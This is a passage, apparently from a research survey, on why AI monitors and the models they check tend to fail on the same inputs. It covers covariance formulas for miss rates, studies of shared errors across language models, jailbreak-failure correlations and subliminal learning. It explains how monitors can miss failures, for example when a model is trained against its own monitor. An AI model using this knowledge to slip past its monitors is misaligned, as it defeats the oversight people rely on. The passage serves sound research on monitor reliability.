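P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When both teams use the same method, the covariance is the variance of θ and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

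Returning to the example, suppose that method B also has a difficulty of 0.1 on 10% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but that its hard inputs are a different 10%. Then 80% of inputs are easy under both methods, and on the remaining 20% exactly one method struggles:

E[θAθB] = 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002.

Each program is as reliable as before, but the programs now fail together about one-sixth as often as independent programs would. In intermediate cases, this advantage disappears quickly as the hard inputs overlap.

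| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard under method B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00100 | 8.4 times as high |
| Half | 0.00051 | 4.3 times as high |
| One in ten | 0.00012 | equal |
| None | 0.00002 | about one-sixth |

One input in ten is hard under method B, so by chance alone, one in ten of the inputs that are hard under method A would also be hard under B. With that overlap, the two methods fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail together less often only if method B does better than usual on the inputs where method A is weak.

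There is little evidence that real methods achieve this. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the launch interceptor data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and regard the practical usefulness of negative correlation as an open question. A different method also helps only if it changes which inputs are hard. Changing the programming language did not change this for the circle mistake, and the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that changing the model has more effect.

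Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] cannot be larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A developer with no reason to prefer either method therefore does at least as well, on average, by using a different method for each version as by picking one at random and using it for both.

This no longer holds if one method is clearly worse. Suppose programs written with method B fail on every input with probability 0.1. Because θB is constant, their failures are independent of those of method A. But a mixed pair fails with probability 0.0109 × 0.1 = 0.00109, slightly more often than two programs written with method A. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for majority votes among three programs, and using diverse methods can make a vote less reliable.

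### The covariance formula for a monitor

The same reasoning applies when the second component is a monitor. Let a(x) be the probability that the monitored model fails on input x, and let m(x) be the probability that the monitor misses the failure, given that the model has failed on x. These can be probabilities even for one particular pair of models, because a language model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. On input x, an undetected failure has probability a(x)m(x), so over all inputs

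P(undetected failure) = E[am] = E[a]E[m] + Cov(a, m).

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) derived an equivalent formula for a program and its checker. Unlike the formulas for two versions, it doesn't require the components to fail independently on each input, because m(x) is already conditional on the model's failure.

Here E[m] is the monitor's average miss rate when every input counts according to how often it occurs. The conditional miss rate, which counts inputs according to how many of the model's failures they produce, is

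P(miss | failure) = E[m] + Cov(a, m) / E[a].

In the earlier example, the model fails with probability 0.001 on the easy 90% of inputs and 0.1 on the hard 10%. If the monitor misses 5% of failures on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones, its miss rate averaged over all inputs is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.5%. But about 92% of the model's failures occur on hard inputs, so the monitor misses about 55% of all failures. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the average miss rate would give about 11 undetected failures in 10,000 tasks, when the true number is about 60.

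Popov and Strigini warn that testers can easily make this mistake. A tester might naturally divide tasks into types, measure the miss rate for each type and weight the results by how common the types are. This gives E[m], but the correct weights are the shares of the model's failures that come from each type. The tester also cannot treat E[m] as a safe upper or lower limit, because the sign of the covariance is usually unknown. The covariance would be positive if ambiguous requests caused errors by both the model and the monitor. It could be negative if the model failed mostly at long calculations and the monitor checked those by running them.

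### What changes when the second component reads the output

A second version receives only the input, so its chance of failing does not depend on what the first version did. A monitor also receives the output, and it may catch one wrong answer to a question while missing another. The value of m(x) is therefore itself an average over the errors that this particular model makes on x:

m(x) = sum over wrong outputs y of P(model produces y | model fails on x) × P(monitor misses y on x).

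Suppose an agent fails at a certain task 10% of the time. Half of its failures are patches that crash, and the monitor misses 2% of these. The other half are patches that mishandle a rare case, and the monitor misses 60% of these. Then m(x) is 31%, and 3.1% of attempts end in an undetected failure. Now suppose a newer agent fails at the same task only 6% of the time, but always by mishandling the rare case. With the same monitor, m(x) rises to 60% and undetected failures rise to 3.6% of attempts, so the monitored system is less reliable even though the agent fails less often.

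For this reason, Popov and Strigini argue that one cannot define the share of failures a checker catches without specifying which system it checks. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in simulated driving. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used a laser sensor to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each saved version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the crashes, allowing the monitor to brake in the last two seconds.

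Training the network further sometimes made the monitor less effective. It could make the network safer on its own while making the car with the monitor less safe. The simulated vehicle was simple and its network was far from fully trained, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would in a mature system.

Reading the output can also make the monitor's task easier. To check a square root, a program only has to square it and compare the result with the original number. Popov and Strigini call a checker complete if its specification covers every possible error. This one is complete, so it can miss an error only if it has a bug. Most checks are partial. For example, a rule that a sine must never exceed 1 catches some wrong values, but it would miss an output of 0.7 when the answer is 0.5, even if the rule is programmed correctly.

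Popov and Strigini quote an argument by Hal Wasserman and Manuel Blum that a simple checker must be doing something essentially different from the program it checks, so the two should make few correlated errors. They reply that engineers once found it just as reasonable to expect separately written versions of a program to fail independently. Wasserman and Blum's argument is strongest for checks like squaring a computed square root to see whether it gives the original number. A language model that reviews a patch often has to work out what a correct patch would do, and may then have much the same difficulties as the model that wrote it.

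### How testing changes the dependence

The models described so far leave out the testing and repair that developers do before using a program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends the models to include this step. Its main analysis assumes that testing reveals every failure the test cases trigger and that programmers repair the faults without introducing new ones.

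Suppose that 20% of programs fail on a particular input before testing, and that half of all possible test suites expose the fault. After testing, a program still fails on this input with probability 0.1. If two versions go through separately chosen suites, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they go through the same suite, half the time it exposes the fault and neither version fails afterwards. The other half of the time, it does not expose the fault, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The average is 0.02, twice as high as with separate suites.

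In general, let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random program still fails on x after testing with suite t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all suites. With separate suites, both versions fail on x with probability ζ(x)². With a shared suite, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen suite and the variance measures how much the result of testing depends on which suite it was. The versions therefore no longer fail independently even on a single known input. This dependence comes on top of the dependence that variation in difficulty creates across inputs. By the same reasoning, a company that tunes a model and its monitor on the same test cases may leave the same gaps in both.

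Keeping test suites separate is not always the best choice. If developers have two suites that are cheap to run, they can run both on both versions. In the example, the joint failure probability is then again 0.01, and each version's own failure probability on that input falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Separate suites make more sense when running the tests is the main expense and each version can go through only one suite. If the versions come from different methods, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so a shared suite could in theory reduce joint failures. Popov and Littlewood did not know how realistic that is.

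Testing can also leave the joint failure rate unchanged. In back-to-back testing, developers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ, so they do not need to know the right answers. If the versions always give the same wrong answer when they fail together, the testing never reveals a joint failure. It removes only the failures that a comparison would have caught anyway. Each version becomes more reliable, but the pair does not, and after enough testing the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs.

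Something similar can happen when developers use a monitor's flags to decide what to repair. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, all equally common, and its monitor always catches 70 and always misses the other 30. If the developers fix everything it flags, the model's failure rate falls by 70%, but the conditional miss rate rises from 30% to 100% and the number of undetected failures stays the same. Training a model directly against its monitor may be worse, since it can turn failures the monitor catches into ones it misses. In either case the monitor raises fewer alarms, and a developer who relies on them could easily mistake this for safety.

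## Measuring how often language models make the same mistakes

Few software projects pay for more than one or two versions of a program, so developers can rarely estimate which inputs are hard for everyone. There is much better data on language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same benchmark questions (standard test questions with known answers) and public leaderboards record each answer. Researchers can count how often two models fail on the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer.

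### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is how often two models are both right or both wrong, but this mostly reflects how accurate they are. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If each were 50% accurate, they would agree only 50% of the time.

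Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes this effect:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if the models had the same accuracies but made their errors independently. If the two models with 90% accuracy match on 90% of questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For the models with 50% accuracy, matching on 90% of questions would give 0.80.

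An error consistency of 0.44 is a large overlap between a monitor and the system it supervises. Each of the two models gets 10% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 5%. When one model is wrong, the other is therefore also wrong half the time, compared with 10% of the time across all questions.

### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of error consistency. The measure counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers, even though comparing the answers would show that at least one was wrong. It also ignores how confident the models are. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models choose different options although their predictions are almost identical.

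Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

To calculate the observed agreement, c_obs, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all questions:

c_obs = average over questions of [p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …].

This is how often the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

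c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative value means they agree less often. The maximum is 1, which requires both models to put all their probability on the same option for every question.

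In the example with 90% accuracy and four options per question, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813 if each model is certain of its choice. If the models choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, c_obs is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.46. If they always choose different wrong options, c_obs is 0.85 and CAPA is 0.20. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

### Shared errors in more than 350 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They applied it to two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford University's HELM, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten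 options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair of models was above chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company was associated with an increase of 6.6 percentage points in the rate of identical wrong answers, and a shared base architecture with a further 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared company was associated with an increase of only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, especially on HELM. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a rate of identical wrong answers about 13.5 points higher than two average models, even if they come from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference is 5 points.

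Models from different companies can also fail in the same way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because every model's error is measured against the same human rating. If the human rater was unusually harsh on a résumé, all the models appear to be wrong in the same direction.

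Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the result doesn't show that the models were wrong, but it does show that the 20 rankings added little to one another. Firms still made better hires with each AI company's latest model than with randomly chosen models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

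Their experiment with model judges is closer to monitoring. They treated one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. A judge of this kind passes a wrong answer only if it would have made the same mistake, so

conditional miss rate = P(judge wrong | model wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

If the two models with 90% accuracy that share half their failures give the same wrong answer in 60% of the shared cases, the judge misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the other model's errors. If the models were independent, it would miss only 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3%. The 60% that Kim and colleagues report for HELM corresponds to the 0.6 in the first calculation, not to the miss rate.

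Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues, who also found that model judges favor models similar to themselves, asked whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They then calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group, so that closely related models would not distort the result. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

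CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks and within their individual categories. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. In a preliminary analysis, using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive.

These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also compare strong models with weak ones rather than new models with old ones, so they do not directly show how similarity has changed over time.

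### Wrong answer keys

Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. If a question's answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. The number of incorrect keys stays the same as models improve, while real errors become less common, so incorrect keys account for a growing share of the errors researchers count.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key could alone make independent models look more alike as they improve. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that two models make their real errors independently. If each model is really wrong on 40% of questions, about one in eight of the questions on which both are marked wrong has a faulty key. If each is really wrong on only 5%, more than nine in ten do, and the two models give the same answer on nearly all of the questions with faulty keys.

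Some benchmark answer keys contain errors that affect models' scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well systems decide which meaning a word has in a sentence, scoring the same answers against successively better keys. The last round of corrections raised language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but raised those of older systems trained specifically for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in the MMLU-Pro key that later benchmarks had inherited.

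Errors in the answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because the team deliberately chose benchmarks that the best models were far from mastering. On such tests, the models' real mistakes greatly outnumber the errors in the key. Key errors are a more serious problem when testing the models of 2026, which answer nearly every question correctly on many older benchmarks.

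Models also share errors on questions whose reference answers are reliable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and audited the reference answers. The audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, but removing them changed the average shared error by only 5.3%. The circle mistake in the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents is another example.

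### Hard questions and tempting answers

Another objection is that some questions are harder than others, which Eckhardt and Lee showed is enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Error consistency and CAPA do not account for this, because each treats a model as equally likely to fail on every question. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain why stronger models are more similar to each other than weaker ones are. Their check leaves open whether difficulty could explain much of the overlap at every level of capability.

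Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a model from educational testing, in which

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the language model's ability, d reflects how easy the item is, and a reflects how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so d also captures how tempting a wrong option is. They assumed that different models' answers are independent once the models' abilities and the item's properties are fixed. Eckhardt and Lee made the same assumption, but without differences in ability.

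Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But this result depends on which models are in the sample, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models seemed to have almost no excess correlation when analyzed alone, but the correlation among them reappeared when models from other companies were added. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the analysis cannot distinguish a shared weakness from a hard question.

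Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain any pattern of errors. In the extreme case, each question has a separate difficulty for each model, which leaves no correlation to explain. They left open whether difficulty alone explains the HELM results, but concluded that it does not explain the errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard. There, they found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

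Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide, which accounts for wrong options that attract many models. They also compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose open-ended answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 between structural difference and shared errors, but it would be hard to explain if shared errors depended only on the questions.

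A poorly chosen baseline can also make models appear to share mistakes when they don't. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of proverbs, reports the share of failing models that chose the most common of three wrong options. This share averages 0.65 for Arabic, compared with 0.33 if the models were spread evenly across the options. But if only two models fail and each picks at random, they choose the same option a third of the time (a share of 1) and different options the rest of the time (a share of 0.5), which averages 0.67. Without knowing how many models failed on each question, readers cannot tell whether 0.65 is high.

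The reason models make the same mistakes matters when a developer chooses a monitor. A model from outside a group may catch mistakes caused by how the group was built, but it will help little with tasks that are hard for every model.

### Beyond multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate shared errors because they offer every model the same few wrong answers, while a monitor reviewing a patch does not choose among four options. Models may also prefer certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that this preference was the largest common pattern among 24 models after overall skill, but it came almost entirely from one very small model.

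*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrected for such preferences using questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also statistically significant. Its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was not, but that comparison used only the 12 questions that both models got wrong.

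Multiple-choice questions can also hide joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, there was no question that every model got wrong. Without them, all the models failed on 10 questions (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the free responses, so some of these failures could be grading errors.

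Chen's larger test included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), and 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%). Problems that every model fails are also the most likely to have a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects a valid answer. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 in mathematics but 0.27 in programming, which is close to the 0.25 for multiple-choice science.

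These correlations do not reveal how often a whole group fails. Chen illustrates this with a model in which every system fails on a fraction π of questions, and each fails independently with probability α on the rest:

P(all m systems fail) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

If π is 5% and α is 20%, two systems both fail on 8.8% of questions and ten systems all fail on 5.0%. Adding more systems cannot bring the joint failure rate below 5%. In the mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed share.

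Errors also overlap in numerical estimates. In the study of small models, two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, and errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, the human figures come from other research, and sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when an event is surprising.

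The evidence closest to how agents work in practice comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the leading agents all solve the same 285 problems and all fail on the same 51. When one agent solves a problem, another also solves it 93.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% that their scores alone would imply. Differences in difficulty and faulty tests that reject correct patches would produce some of this overlap. Several entries also use the same underlying model with different supporting software, which may add to it.

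### Has the trend continued?

Recent models still make many of the same errors. Chen compared 15 current models and found that the average error correlation between models from different families was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Within families, the figures were only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, the results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on individual questions had a correlation of 0.94. *ORQA* excludes questions that three weaker models all answered correctly, which makes the exact figure hard to interpret.

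It is less clear that similarity still rises with capability. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports the same trend as Goel and colleagues, using a similar measure. But in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Chen did not compare groups of models by accuracy. The best evidence for the trend is therefore still the multiple-choice studies of 2025, which tested models that are now well behind the frontier.

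Training models to reason before they answer may have made a second opinion from the same model less useful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and in all ten comparisons a model's wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on.

### From correlation to missed errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something closer to a monitor's task. Fifteen open-weight models judged whether given claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

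P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The models' errors were correlated even on simple, carefully checked statements (ρ = 0.28), which is further evidence that incorrect answer keys are not the main cause of the correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%).

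The formula shows why a lower correlation may help so little. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but it rises back to 9.8% if the less correlated monitor accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%. Neither model wrote the claims in this experiment, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other wrote.

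## How monitors and monitored models come to share blind spots

Counting shared errors shows that two models fail together but doesn't explain why. A monitor and the model it monitors may share blind spots because they were trained on the same text, descend from the same base model, or work from the same instructions and feedback. Even models with none of this in common can develop the same blind spots if developers use the monitor's flags to correct the monitored model.

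### Overlapping training text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* notes that all the major developers use large portions of the public internet for this, so models from competing companies learn from many of the same pages.

Training data can cause a monitor and the model it supervises to miss the same problem in two ways. First, both may learn the same bad pattern. If thousands of online tutorials build a database query in the same insecure way, a coding agent may copy it and its reviewer may regard it as normal. Second, the relevant information may be missing from all the training data. No public text describes a company's internal software, for example, so an agent may guess how an internal function behaves, and the reviewer has no basis for objecting.

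Models that share a misconception should give the same wrong answer, while models that lack information may guess differently. Kim and colleagues found a high rate of identical wrong answers, which is therefore easier to explain by misconceptions or tempting options than by missing information alone. But a monitor that only checks whether an answer looks plausible can miss either kind of error.

There is little direct evidence about how much of the overlap comes from shared text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that shared text, similar feedback training and similar architectures may cause correlated forecasting errors, but does not test these explanations. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with simple word statistics during pretraining and found that different models went through similar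 phases. This fits the idea that models learn much the same things from any large body of text, but the study did not measure whether they make the same mistakes.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models pretrained on 25 data recipes, where a recipe is a source of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. Each recipe had three pretraining runs, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 models, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models with a billion parameters each.

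The study then measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Across prompts, the failure rates of models from different pretraining runs on the same recipe had a correlation of 0.811. The correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models trained on different recipes.

Changing the data therefore had little effect on which prompts a model failed on. It had more effect on how often the model failed overall, and the data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation between models. This does not rule out shared text as a cause of shared failures, because two recipes can be different filterings of the same source. The models also had the same safety training, and some prompts were harder to refuse than others.

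### A shared base model

Developers can build a monitor by fine-tuning (training further) the base model that the monitored model came from. The two models then start with the same knowledge and internal representations, and fine-tuning may leave much of this unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of shared pretraining. Two models from the same pretraining run that differed only in the order of their safety training had failure rates that correlated at 0.984. For separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data lowered it further, but by less than a fifth as much. The same pattern appeared in all 25 recipes and in smaller models. Two of the researchers also labeled 1,200 responses by hand, and their labels confirmed that models from the same run were more alike.

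Part of the agreement came from prompts that were easy or hard for every model. The researchers could estimate and subtract these effects on a subset of prompts that combined a known set of requests with a known set of jailbreak templates. The gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Repeating one pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, but on different hardware and software, produced models that resembled the original barely more than a model trained with a different seed did. Small numerical differences during training apparently made the models diverge. Two models failed alike because they came from the same finished network, and building a second network by the same procedure did not have this effect.

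How much a separate training run helps depends on which failures matter. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a second model from the same run failed 99.4% as often as the first, a model from another run on the same data 93.1% as often, and a model trained on different data 91.9% as often. If monitors were vulnerable in the same way, one trained separately would protect against these prompts only slightly better than one from the same run. However, these models were all answering requests, and none was judging another model's response.

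A monitor trained on another model's answers can also inherit some of that model's errors, though far from all of them. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, training the larger model in each pair on labels from the smaller one. Some questions were ones the smaller model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on the true labels. The larger model still answered 71.9% of these correctly after training on the smaller model's labels. It also learned some correct answers it would otherwise have missed.

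### Subliminal learning

Removing visible errors from the training data may not be enough to keep a model from inheriting them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They filter its answers to remove any reference to the trait. They then train a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers without showing it the teacher's instructions. When asked for its favorite animal, the student is more likely to choose an owl.

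*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, using 10,000 number sequences to train each student and 50 questions to test it. Training a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But when the researchers removed the standard instructions used during training, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

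Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' common starting point. Under certain conditions, a student that learns to imitate a teacher's outputs also moves closer to the teacher in other respects, whatever the outputs are about. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced the change inside two models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift when it trains on the teacher's numbers. Removing this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

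Only a small part of the data seems to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the effect depends on "divergence tokens", the rare points in a sequence where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removes the effect.

Later studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's trait came from written instructions, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, in place of the full model and found that the effect depended on the adapter's size. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared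 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related traits, although individual traits varied considerably in how strongly they transferred.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to have the same base model. They used small models whose starting weights, data order and training text they could vary separately. They compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and how much these students' preference typically rose relative to a matched control.

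| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model thus made transfer much stronger, but it was not necessary. Unlike Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. Both results may be correct for the models tested, since most of Tang's experiments used models with 160 million parameters, while the Qwen model has 7 billion.

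A second experiment by Tang and colleagues resembles a method that developers increasingly use. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher provided its probabilities for each next word. Students did not consistently learn more from a teacher built on their own base model, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer was easier to explain because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and removing the names from the calculation greatly reduced it.

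These experiments give developers a reason not to rely on filtering alone when they train a monitor on the monitored model's outputs. They do not show that the monitor will miss the model's failures, because none of them tested whether a student would overlook its teacher's mistakes. A preference for wolves is also a much simpler trait than a tendency to overlook a certain kind of bug.

### The same instructions and feedback

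Suppose an agent is told to delete inactive accounts, but its instructions do not define "inactive". The agent may delete every account without a login in the past month, when the company meant the past year. A monitor that reads the same instructions may make the same assumption and approve the deletion.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports that three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference used a scale factor that the specification had never defined. The models' figures were reasonable under the specification, so a monitor using it would have had no reason to reject them. Shared errors like this can also help developers find a bad specification. When several models fail in exactly the same way, the researchers check the instructions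 and the reference before blaming the models.

Models can also read unstated requirements into a specification. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests that language models had written and found that 28 expected behavior nobody had requested. The paper proposes generating code and tests separately and keeping the tests that agree with the code. This can remove a misreading that occurs only once, but an invalid test will survive if the code rests on the same misreading.

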